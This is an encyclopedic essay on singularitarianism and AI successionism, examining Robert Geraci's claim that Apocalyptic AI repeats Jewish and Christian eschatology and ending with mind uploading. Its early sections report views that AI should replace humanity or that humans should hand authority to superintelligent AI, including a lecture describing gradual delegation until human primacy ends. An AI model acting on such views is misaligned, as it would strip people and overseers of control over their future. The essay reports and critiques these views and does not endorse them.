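# The singularity and AI succession as secularized eschatology

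## What singularitarians and AI successionists believe

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. People who expect it disagree about what will follow. Some hope to live on as software, some fear that everyone will die, and some think machines should take humanity's place. Since the 1990s, scholars of religion have argued that the hopeful versions repeat Jewish and Christian teachings about the end of the world in technical language. Judging that claim requires knowing who believes what, because both admirers and critics tend to treat several separate beliefs as one.

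### The beliefs, and how they come apart

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He described four ways it might happen: a computer might "wake up" with superhuman intelligence; a large network might do so together with its users; the link between brains and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Only the first clearly produces a mind separate from humans. Vinge also thought the singularity might endanger humanity's existence. A person can therefore expect the singularity without wanting it or believing that machines will replace anyone.

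Singularitarianism is the view that the singularity is likely, that it is desirable if guided well, and that people should work to bring it about safely. When the word "singularitarian" first appeared, in 1991, it meant only someone who believed in the singularity, and the activist sense came later. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, set out a creed for the movement in *The Singularitarian Principles*, where he insisted that the singularity was a secular and non-mystical event.

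Yudkowsky's career shows how unstable this combination of beliefs can be. Konstantinou writes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that the teenage Yudkowsky was "on the side of the machines". He hoped that superior digital beings would replace humans or merge with them and then fill the galaxy. In 2000 he helped found an institute to hasten superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He
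continued to expect the singularity, but within eight months he had begun to doubt that great intelligence brings benevolence, and he turned to the problem of making such a system friendly to people.

Transhumanism is broader and older than either. Transhumanists hold that humans may and should use technology to overcome their biological limits, which covers longer lives and sharper memories as well as anything to do with AI. Their most radical hope is mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer or copying of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. A guest on a podcast that The Nation (2024) carried summed up the reasoning behind it: neural activity is a set of patterns, a computer could hold the same patterns, and so the person could live forever. (Whether the thing in the computer would be that person is a separate problem, and a hard one.)

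AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place, even if humans die out. Some versions set almost no conditions on the AIs that replace us. *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AIs would be more acceptable heirs if they were conscious, were many distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and kept up art, philosophy and curiosity.

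A person can want to be uploaded without being a successionist. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud, and in 2018 he signed up with a startup, Nectome, to have it digitized when he dies. Yet he describes the bad outcome of superintelligence as "lights out for all of us", and in November 2026 he called for safeguarding human authority over the future, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*.

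The opposite case appears in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), in which the journalist Sigal Samuel recounts a 2025 conversation in New York with a researcher at one of the major AI companies. He told her it would be all right if no humans survived. He did not suggest that he would live on himself, but he reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense, because the AIs had been trained on human text. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it."

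One critic would deny that Altman belongs on the other side of the line. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile opinion piece that collects his statements on uploading, argues that his good outcome would itself be human extinction, because no members of the species would remain once everyone had become software. It cites a 2017 blog post in which Altman guessed that humans would either serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge with it. The disagreement depends on what "human" means. Universal uploading ends humanity if the word means a biological organism, but not if it means persons with a certain past, memories and attachments. On the second definition, humanity continues in a different body, which is what transhumanists usually say they want. The question matters less to a successionist, who would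 accept the outcome under either definition.

### The people

Seven names recur in the debate.

- Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University. His 1993 essay is the usual starting point for modern talk of the singularity.
- Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988), in which he described a procedure for uploading and presented intelligent robots as humanity's offspring and heirs.
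- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and puts the date at about 2045.
- Larry Page co-founded Google. In 2015, when Elon Musk was celebrating his birthday, Page told him that digital minds were the "natural and desirable next step" in the evolution of the cosmos. The wording is as the physicist Max Tegmark recalled it in his book *Life 3.0*, which Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* cites. Page also accused Musk of "speciesism", an unfair preference for one's own species.
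- Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta, received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in 2025. He compares AIs to children and told the writer David A. Price, whose Wall Street Journal essay Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".
- Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. The movement wants AI developed as fast as possible and has, in his words, "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".
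- Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that the purpose of building advanced AI should be to make a "worthy successor" to humanity.

The list mixes two generations with different hopes. Kurzweil offers his readers a future they might live to enjoy. Page, Sutton, Verdon and Faggella speak mostly about the universe or intelligence in general, and much less about what happens to the reader. Moravec belongs to both groups, since he wrote about uploads and robot heirs in the same book.

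### The Worthy Successor symposium

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "worthy successor," which Samuel explains as an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. Her May 2026 Vox report is the fullest public description of a gathering of successionists.

According to Samuel, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with staff of think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. She doesn't say how many. She attended on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers when quoting people.

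Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool that lets humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and said he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". In his own talk, Faggella asked whether people should tie all their moral aspirations forever to "23 chromosomes". He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and suggested that AI might carry it much further. The audience applauded loudly.

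Afterwards a couple of dozen people went on to a hotel balcony for drinks, where they turned out to agree less than the applause had suggested. Some did not call themselves successionists. Samuel met transhumanists, who wanted some version of humanity to continue on better hardware, and posthumanists, who wanted descendants that leave humanity behind. A biologist hoped humans would merge with AI, and wanted to let AI design the merger and then "take it off the leash". He added that only a select group of people would make the transition. The company researcher said on the same balcony that he could accept the end of the species.

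This one report is good evidence that some people who build AI hold the view, and that at least one of them will say so to a journalist if she withholds his name. It is poor evidence of how many hold it, because an advocate chose the guests and not all of them were believers. Carson came to disagree, and Samuel, who grew up with a Jewish teaching that the world was created for each person, came as an open opponent. The attendance of employees from three AI companies is little evidence of what their thousands of absent colleagues believe. Faggella's remark to Carson even suggests that believers are not a majority, since he thought this was the only such gathering in the country.

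Samuel nevertheless concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Part of her evidence is that powerful people sympathize with e/acc. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints." Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Altman told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me," though this reads more like a boast to a competitor than a statement about the fate of humanity. These are signs of influence, but mostly of enthusiasm for speed. Someone can want AI quickly because he expects it to cure diseases and make him rich, and still be appalled by the idea of human extinction.

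### How common the view is

Price was more cautious than Samuel in an October 2025 essay, judging successionism a niche position with some influential believers. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why people who build AI might find the view attractive, likewise treats it as less common than other justifications for the work, such as the idea that it is better if the good guys get there first. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who reports on San Francisco's AI subcultures, found belief in a worthy successor there too. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a June 2026 interview with her lists it beside genuine optimism for humanity, technological determinism and fear of a "permanent underclass". Together, these accounts make it likely that the view is real and present in more than one circle, but none includes a count of the people who hold it.

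The large surveys of AI researchers do not supply one, because they measure how likely researchers think extinction is, not who would accept it. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked people who publish on machine learning to divide their probability among five outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good", such as a rapid increase in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the median respondent gave the "extremely bad" outcome 5%. The group's 2023 survey worded the question in four ways, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

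Those figures don't measure approval, and the wording of the 2022 question would have hidden any successionists among the respondents. Someone who expected machines to replace humans, and welcomed it, had to choose between a top category whose example was human flourishing and a bottom category whose example was the outcome they welcomed. Nobody seems to have asked a comparable sample directly whether they would accept replacement, so estimates of the movement's size are still impressions.

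A view close to successionism is that humans will, or should, hand authority to superintelligent AI and live on under its care. Anecdotal reports of this view multiplied in the autumn of 2026, and they are easily mistaken for evidence about successionism. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a big AI lab who expected this outcome. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no other option, and it was much better than what he really feared, "which is that we might all die". After three weeks of living in San Francisco, she had already found such thinking not unusual. In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture at Harvard, an OpenAI employee speaking for himself described a widespread and mostly unspoken assumption that human primacy over world affairs will end. He said that some who hold it think the result will be good, while others are merely resigned. He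 despises the idea, but he explained how it could happen without machines rebelling, because each company gains by delegating decisions to AI until people have delegated nearly everything.

The question became a public quarrel on 25 November, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that executives at other companies were objecting to a view common inside Anthropic. Citing unnamed sources, Mills wrote that some employees close to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed that humans will and should safely hand over authority. Mills also reported an old internal slide whose vision for a better world was a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A critic's post, *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, attributes the slide to the co-founder Jared Kaplan and gives a fuller wording, in which the phrase appears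 in parentheses within a question about the next five, ten and fifteen years. It is unclear from the wording alone whether the phrase was a statement of belief or a joke.

Amodei rejected the report the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He demanded that AI stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also complained that people confuse AI ruling the world with AI driving a car or designing a cancer drug (NDTV Profit, *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). A company spokesperson added that Anthropic trains its Claude models to preserve human control.

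Even if Mills's sources are entirely accurate, they describe people who want humans to survive and be looked after. Teslo's informant accepted AI rule because he dreaded extinction. A successionist can accept it without any assurance that humans will survive. In both views, a power greater than humanity settles humanity's future, and readers who know the Bible have been quick to notice this.

### The religious terms

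Eschatology is teaching about the last things: the end of history, judgement, and the final state of people and the world. One example is the vision in Isaiah 2, in which God judges between the nations in the latter days and they beat their swords into ploughshares. The passage gives no date for this end and describes no catastrophe before it.

Apocalypticism is the more urgent belief that the present corrupt order will soon be overthrown and replaced by a transformed world. The Book of Daniel reached its final form around 165 BCE, when the Greek king Antiochus IV was persecuting the Jews of Judea. Its seer watches four beasts that symbolize successive empires. Daniel's first readers understood the last beast as the government they lived under. A heavenly court destroys it, and God's holy people receive a kingdom that never ends.

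Millenarianism is the expectation of a collective, imminent and total salvation on earth. The name comes from the thousand years in the Book of Revelation, a Christian text of the late first century CE, in which an angel binds Satan and the martyrs rise to reign with Christ. Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, took this to mean a literal kingdom on earth, with harvests.

An essay from the Social Science Research Council breaks such stories into six stages: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue through higher powers or greater wisdom, and a utopia. The singularity fits this pattern easily, but so do many stories that owe nothing to the Book of Daniel. The essay's own secular example of the rescue is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, as in a disaster film. A similar plot is a reason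 to look for a connection, but establishing one requires more specific evidence.

Both critics and proponents have considered whether these beliefs are religious. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision", and repeated the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase for it, "the rapture for nerds". Kurzweil answers that his forecasts rest on data about the exponential growth of computing. Samuel, in The Gray Area's *The people who want AI to replace us*, discusses how successionism borrows from old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. Verdon himself calls e/acc a "meta-religion" and speaks of "having faith" in the universe's drive towards intelligence.

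They disagree about whether the religious description is accurate and about what follows if it is. The description may well fit some beliefs and not others. Advocates of uploading promise people a life after death, which is at least a subject of eschatology. A successionist who expects to die with everyone else promises salvation to no living person, and it is not obvious that such a doctrine is millenarian. Horgan plainly thought that calling the singularity religious was a reason to drop the idea. A singularitarian could grant every resemblance and reply that the origin of the hope has no bearing on whether the machines will arrive.

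## Geraci's account of Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion then at Manhattan College in New York, went beyond Horgan and MacLeod's label and made a comparison detailed enough to check. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers felt alienated in the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies so that they could live there. He found the same features in popular science books on robotics and AI, and he called those books and their shared outlook "Apocalyptic AI". His later book with the same main title (Geraci, 2010) extended the argument from texts to people.

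The book also puts a fourth feature, dualism, ahead of the other three. *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) quotes the book's definition, which connects the four features. Believers divide the world into a good side and a bad side, suffer because of the division, expect a new world that will abolish it, and need new bodies to enter that world. Geraci adds that this technological faith "directly borrows its sacred worldview from apocalyptic Judaism and Christianity". He is claiming historical influence as well as resemblance, but comparing the two sets of texts can test only the resemblance.

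Geraci's modern sources are mainly Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) lists ancient texts including 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Corinthians and Revelation. The Jewish works 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra date from the decades after a Roman army destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE, though both are set around the Babylonian destruction of the city more than six centuries earlier. Paul wrote the letter 1 Corinthians in the 50s CE.

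### The four elements compared

The first feature is dualism. In 4 Ezra an angel explains that God "has made not one world but two", the present one, narrow and full of toil, and a better one to come. Baruch tells his people that everything in the present world will pass away and the world to come will not decay. Paul calls his own time "the present evil age". Revelation also divides people into those who carry the mark of the beast and those who carry the seal of God. Geraci finds a division between mind and body in Moravec and Kurzweil, with machines and software on the good side and biology on the bad.

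The parallel with ancient apocalyptic dualism is loose, because the ancient division is moral, whereas Moravec faults the body for being slow and fragile, not for being sinful. Geraci later conceded part of the point in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an extract from a book comparing India and the United States. He notes there that most apocalyptic believers objected to the bodies of sinful people, not to bodies in general. A general preference for mind over body seems closer to Plato than to 4 Ezra.

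Alienation has a similar problem. In Babylon, thirty years after Jerusalem fell, Ezra asks God whether the Babylonians behave any better than the people they conquered. In Revelation, the souls of murdered believers ask how long God will wait before he avenges them. Baruch laments over the ruins of Jerusalem that the dead are better off than the living. Their grievance is that the wrong side is winning despite God's promises.

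In *Mind Children*, Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Kurzweil objects to the slowness of the brain as well as to mortality, and promises that after the singularity "our mortality will be in our own hands". Ancient and modern writers both hate death, so there is some real overlap, but Kurzweil is not oppressed. Geraci answers that even well-off Jews felt a crisis under Greek and Roman rule, and he treats death as the most visible sign of evil's reign. This preserves the parallel but makes it less distinctive, because if hating death is enough to make someone alienated, nearly everyone is.

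The match is much closer for the new world. The seer of Revelation sees a new heaven and a new earth, where death and mourning are gone. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect the whole cosmos to change. In *Robot*, machines spread out from Earth in what Moravec calls a "physical affair", and they leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". He names this expanding computation the Mind Fire. Kurzweil writes of the universe "waking up" as intelligence spreads through its "dumb" matter and turns it into something that thinks.

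Kurzweil and the ancient writers also both present the new world as certain and close. The ancient writers are certain because God has fixed the plan. Kurzweil bases his certainty on what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that each advance in an evolving system provides better tools for making the next, so that progress speeds up exponentially in both biology and technology. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, a journal article published in the same year as the book, Geraci (2010) interprets this as evolution taking the role that God has in the ancient texts. Kurzweil's appeal to data is relevant to his reasons for the belief, but it doesn't make the belief any less similar to the ancient one.

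Geraci and Robinson also see the "obvious influence" of Revelation's two-stage apocalypse in Moravec's order of events. In Revelation, the thousand-year reign comes first, and only then does the old earth pass away and the New Jerusalem come down. In Moravec's first stage, robots do the work and people enjoy a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden. In the second, the minds that count are no longer biological.

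4 Ezra is even closer to what Moravec describes, because it has a pleasant interval on earth followed by the death of every human being. The messiah and his companions rejoice for four hundred years, and then he dies, along with everyone else who draws breath. The world returns to silence for seven days before the dead rise. 2 Baruch even has the abundance, with vines that bear a thousand branches and a thousand clusters on each branch.

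Still, "obvious" is too strong. A roboticist who expects machines to take over ordinary labour first and surpass humans in everything later will have a two-stage forecast even if he has never read the Bible.

The last element is the purified body. Paul tells the Corinthians that "flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God", that the dead will rise with imperishable bodies, and that those still alive will change in the twinkling of an eye. In 2 Baruch, the earth first gives back the dead exactly as they were, so that the living can recognize them, and the righteous then take on the splendour of angels. In 4 Ezra, their faces shine like the sun.

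Moravec and Kurzweil predict that human minds will be copied into machines, where they will think faster than any brain and never die, because they can always be copied again. These minds will need robot bodies at first, but not later, since in a virtual environment, Kurzweil says, "a virtual body will do just fine". The apostle Paul would not have accepted that last step, because he expected an actual new body.

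Geraci's best single piece of evidence for a specifically Jewish and Christian pattern is that both Moravec and Kurzweil expect future minds to "resurrect" the dead by simulating them closely enough to make a near-perfect replica. A sceptic might find the wish to live forever less impressive than the bodies, since people have always wanted to live forever, but this expected resurrection is harder to dismiss. The forecast about computing power doesn't require it, and it would be no use to someone who merely wanted to escape his own death.

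### What has no counterpart

Geraci acknowledges that these authors almost uniformly reject the existence of God. Evolution can replace God as the force that makes the outcome certain, but it cannot fill God's other roles. Ezra spends much of his book arguing with God, through an angel, about whether God is being fair, while Moravec has no one to whom he could make such a complaint. Cole-Turner finds a kind of god in Kurzweil's work, but it arrives at the end, when intelligence has filled the universe, and is as much an effect of history as a cause of it.

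In Apocalyptic AI, no one sits in judgement either. In Revelation, the dead stand before a throne and open books, and those whose names are missing from the book of life go into a lake of fire. In 4 Ezra, the furnace of hell appears opposite the paradise of delight. In 2 Baruch, the wicked waste away as they watch the righteous turn into angels. Moravec instead expects the market to eliminate antisocial software, which he predicts "would sell poorly" and will soon "cease being manufactured".

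So there is no moral division into saved and damned either. Ezra is most distressed by how few people will be saved, whereas in Moravec's scheme anyone can come back whose mind a computer can reconstruct, the murderer as well as his victim. Some people might miss out because they refused to upload or couldn't pay, but not as a judgment on how they had lived. The nearest thing to two opposed camps in Geraci's sources is in Hugo de Garis's *The Artilect War* (2005), but even there the "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and the "Terrans", who don't, are divided by that question rather than by moral merit.

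Geraci claims in his book that the promises of Apocalyptic AI are "almost identical" to those of the Jewish and Christian traditions (quoted in Ali 2019, *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*). This is defensible if "promises" means immortality, a transformed universe and the return of the dead. But the ancient writers promised these things as part of an answer to a question about justice. Ezra asks why God lets the wicked prosper, and part of the reply is that the faces of the righteous will shine. Moravec and Kurzweil promise the same kinds of rewards without taking up the question of justice.

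### The roboticists, the gamers and the money

For *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists and AI researchers and did fieldwork in Second Life, an online world where people move around as avatars. To his credit, he reports some findings that do little to support his argument.

Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked and where belief in uploading should have been common if it was common anywhere in professional robotics. Many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before, though many of the older faculty knew Moravec, many had read *Mind Children*, and quite a few of the graduate students had met the ideas in science fiction. Geraci thinks it odd that the apocalyptic imagination is so inconspicuous while "permeating" these communities. A simpler explanation is that most of them had heard of the ideas and weren't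 very interested, and Geraci agrees that nobody needs to believe in uploading to build a firefighting robot.

Geraci also surveyed robotics hobbyists and found that 30 percent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. The article does not give the number of respondents. He recruited them through robots.net and other channels, so the sample was self-selected. The result also doesn't show how many of those who had read Kurzweil believed him.

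Geraci's use of the engineering press has a similar weakness. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine with more than 385,000 professional readers, ran a special report on the singularity. Most of the contributors thought it a long way off or impossible, and two essays defended it. Geraci counts the report as "further proof" of the movement's importance because the editors considered the subject worth debating. The report does show that engineers had heard of the idea, but if mostly sceptical coverage supports his thesis, it is hard to say what coverage would count against it.

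The Second Life material is better evidence of actual belief. Geraci says that many residents already wished to live forever in Second Life or somewhere like it. He gave a talk there on 30 March 2010, and the transhumanist blogger Prisco (2010) praised both the talk and the book, writing that Geraci had done "field reconnaissance work behind transhumanist lines". Since Prisco was one of the people under study, his praise suggests that the portrait is probably not a caricature, but it doesn't show that ordinary residents shared the hope. In a passage quoted by HuffPost's *Imaginary Places*, Geraci calls transhumanism a religious movement that individuals brought to Second Life because they saw it as the ideal place for the Mind Fire, so these believers held their beliefs before they joined. Geraci later studied World of Warcraft players and found that some of them would like to move their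 minds into the game, according to Religion News Service.

Geraci's largest claim is that Apocalyptic AI brings in money for research. Some of the connections between the two are real. William Sims Bainbridge, a program director at the US National Science Foundation, co-edited the proceedings of a 2001 government-sponsored conference on technologies for enhancing human performance. He was also a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wanted to make uploading possible. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill, which became law in December 2003, and a 2007 report by a congressional committee discussed the singularity. Kurzweil also co-founded Singularity University with backing from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate programme.

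Geraci concludes from this that advocacy by "Kurzweil and others" led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. That claim depends heavily on the "others". Chemists, chip makers and members of Congress with laboratories in their districts had ordinary reasons to want the money, and Geraci offers no way to separate Kurzweil's contribution from theirs. The money was also for nanotechnology, not AI. The evidence shows that people with apocalyptic hopes had access to officials, and that one of them, Bainbridge, was an official, but it does not show that their hopes caused the increase in spending.

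Geraci says the subject matters because the public should be able to debate religious claims presented as popular science, whether or not they are plausible. He is less neutral in *Engineering Prophecies*, where he writes that the parallels "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies". This is a much bolder use of the comparison and needs its own argument.

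### The rapture, and other possible ancestors

Ronald Cole-Turner, a theologian at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, compared Kurzweil with three contemporary Christians, all popular American writers. The closest match was Hal Lindsey, whose *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole Carlson, taught a large readership to expect the rapture, the moment when Jesus takes believers up from the earth to meet him in the air.

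Cole-Turner finds that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect the coming changes to happen within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. Lindsey, for instance, thought the changes could all take place within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948.

| | Lindsey | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political crises in the Middle East | Technology speeds up |
| 2 | The rapture | People upload their minds |
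| 3 | Seven years of tribulation under the Antichrist | The singularity |
| 4 | Jesus returns, judges the dead and reigns for 1,000 years | Intelligence fills our region of the universe |
| 5 | A final revolt fails | Possibly, the intelligence leaves for a universe of its own making |
| 6 | God remakes the cosmos | Intelligence fills the whole universe, then creates others |

The first and last rows match quite well, but the middle rows do not. Kurzweil has nothing like the tribulation. Transcension, in Kurzweil's fifth row, reminds Cole-Turner of the rapture. It is a speculation that Kurzweil takes from the futurist John Smart, and it comes near the end of the story, after the singularity, while the rapture comes near the beginning.

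Cole-Turner notes differences between Lindsey and Kurzweil. In Lindsey's account technology only makes things worse, while in Kurzweil's it saves us. Lindsey gives people almost nothing to do except accept Jesus, whereas Kurzweil has them build the machines, though even he has superhuman intelligence take over afterwards. Cole-Turner thinks Kurzweil is closer in mood to Rob Bell, the gentler evangelical who wrote *Love Wins*. He also compares Kurzweil's late-arriving god with Alfred North Whitehead's philosophy, in which God is still developing along with the world.

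That makes several candidates from one article, and other writers have added more. First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* treats the singularity as the rapture, on the grounds that each happens at a definite moment and that belief in either rests on faith. The Social Science Research Council essay with the six-stage pattern stresses the upheaval that must come before the new Eden. Authors including David Noble and Erik Davis trace modern technological hopes to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit.

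These comparisons perhaps strengthen Geraci's case a little. Lindsey took his material from Revelation and Paul, so if Kurzweil resembles Revelation, he should resemble Lindsey too, and he does. But for the same reason, Cole-Turner's result isn't independent support.

A critic of the whole method could say, with some justice, that the disagreements are more worrying. In one comparison the rapture corresponds to the singularity, and in another to something that happens long after it. For Geraci the important parallel is between uploading and the resurrection of the body. When the same forecast can be matched to religious ideas in so many ways, the people doing the matching have a lot of freedom.

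Geraci's four elements, if stated loosely, also fit a campaign to vaccinate the world against measles, which nobody thinks is religious. Its organizers divide the world into disease and health, are distressed that disease is winning in some places, and look forward to a world without measles in which everyone's body has been changed by having antibodies. A strict version, which requires a transformed cosmos, immortal bodies and the dead brought back, excludes the vaccinators and still includes Moravec and Kurzweil. The thesis needs this strict version, which covers fewer people.

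### Too few books

Only four of the six authors Geraci lists clearly fit the whole pattern. His principal texts are four books by two men, and he names four supporting authors: Marvin Minsky, Kevin Warwick, Hugo de Garis and David Levy. But he notes that Warwick expects people to become cyborgs and keep their bodies, and that Levy doesn't say precisely whether or how anyone will upload.

Geraci's account is also somewhat circular. He explains that these books are called Apocalyptic AI because they closely parallel apocalyptic movements. If the parallels determine which books belong to the genre, it is no surprise that the books have them.

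Geraci would reply that he never claimed to describe the whole field of AI, only a genre of popular writing, and that a few books can matter a great deal if enough people absorb them. The second point is sound. By 2009 *Rolling Stone* had profiled Kurzweil, and the Tribeca Film Festival had picked a documentary about him as one of 24 films from more than 2,200 submissions. But Geraci also counts novelists such as Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow as spreading the message, while acknowledging that they look for what could go wrong with it. Stross's uploaded minds end up as currency in a degenerate machine economy. A reader could easily absorb the ideas from that story without coming to share the hope.

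The newer successionists, such as Page and Faggella, fall outside the strict version too, because they offer nobody a purified body.

### What Geraci left out

Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, objects instead that Geraci pays too little attention to race. He accepts Geraci's account of the split between mind and body, but asks whose body it is. When Geraci writes about "our traditionally religious concerns", Ali asks who "we" are. He found only two references to race in the works he consulted. Geraci had said in the 2010 book that a full history would deal with ethnicity, gender and class, but that he would concentrate on other things.

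Ali thinks this omission distorts the history. Medieval Christians developed much of their apocalyptic thinking in conflict with Muslims. Joachim of Fiore identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who took Jerusalem in 1187, as an Antichrist figure, and Columbus, who held views like Joachim's, saw himself as helping to free Jerusalem from the infidels. Geraci never says who the Antichrist was supposed to be, although he cites Noble, who discusses all this. Ali argues that Geraci turns a tradition that defined itself against an enemy into a set of ideas about bodies and death.

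Ali goes much further, suggesting that Apocalyptic AI and talk of the "existential risk" that AI poses to humanity may be a strategy for preserving white dominance at a time when non-white people are challenging it. In his account, Europeans once drew a line between themselves as human and others as less than human. Now that those others have claimed the title of human, the line is drawn between humans and transhumans.

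I find the first part of the criticism hard to answer, as most historians would, because the crusading background is documented and Geraci left it out. The second part is much weaker.

Ali offers demographic evidence that the Apocalyptic AI community is mostly white, male and Western, which few people would dispute. But a group's make-up doesn't show what its ideas are for. Ali presents the claim as a suggestion, and allows that the strategy may be "merely rhetorical" and that transhumanism has other causes. He later continues the same argument in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024).

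Geraci and Robinson published Ali's article in the 2019 symposium they introduced, called it a "powerful remonstrance", and agreed that critical race theory was vital to their field. In the extract from his later book, Geraci writes that apocalyptic thinking permeated medieval Europe, especially as Europeans engaged with Muslims. He makes Ali's point about Islam in that one clause but does not discuss race there.

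### Japan and India

If Apocalyptic AI comes from Jewish and Christian tradition, engineers in countries with other religions should be less drawn to it. Geraci looked first at Japan. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and in the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though he also said no one can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. In this setting, robots become part of the existing world, and people don't need to leave their bodies.

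The evidence from Japan fits the thesis, but Japan is only one country, and it differs from the United States in many ways besides religion. Geraci said that the work on Japan needed considerably more data, and that scholars had "no idea" how India's religious traditions might affect robotics there. AI and Faith lists two books he later wrote on the subject. *Temples of Modernity* (2018) is about nationalism, Hinduism and transhumanism in South Indian science, and *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* compares India with the United States.

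India is a harder test than Japan because so many of its engineers train and work with Americans and can read Kurzweil in English. If engineers in a South Indian laboratory hold transhumanist hopes, those hopes might have come from his books, from Hindu tradition, or from no religion at all. To distinguish these sources, a researcher would have to find out what the engineers believed before they read Kurzweil.

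## Mind uploading compared with the soul and the resurrection

Geraci likens uploading to the imperishable bodies that Paul promised the Corinthians. Other critics liken it to the immortal soul, or to the ancient Gnostics' wish to escape matter altogether. These ideas conflict, so uploading can't closely resemble all of them. Which one it resembles depends partly on what would happen to the person being uploaded.

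### Scan, model, run

Uploading takes three steps. A machine scans a brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, software turns the record into a working model, and a computer runs the model. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University published a roadmap for uploading. Its main distinction, as Paura (2019) explains in *A Rapture of the Nerds?*, is between a simulation, which only has to produce the same results as the original, and an emulation, which has to reproduce the causes at work inside it. Uploading requires an emulation, so a chatbot that had learned from someone's letters would not count, even if it simulated her quite well.

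In the best-known version, the patient stays awake. Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, imagines a robot surgeon that opens the skull and studies a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface of the brain. The surgeon writes a program that behaves as the clump does, runs it on a computer next to the patient, and wires it to receive the same inputs as the neurons. The patient can press a button to switch the program into the circuit in place of the clump, and release it to switch the neurons back in. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the new connection permanent, removes the clump and moves on to the next one. By the end, the whole mind is running on the computer, and the patient has not lost consciousness or even a train of thought. The computer then goes into a new body "in the style, color and material of your choice".

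The procedure leaves no obvious moment at which the patient could have died. But the button tests only whether the program does the same job as the neurons it replaces. If the program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that those neurons sent, the neurons that control speech get the same inputs as before, so the patient will report no change even if some experience has vanished. It remains disputed whether doing the same job is enough to preserve a mind.

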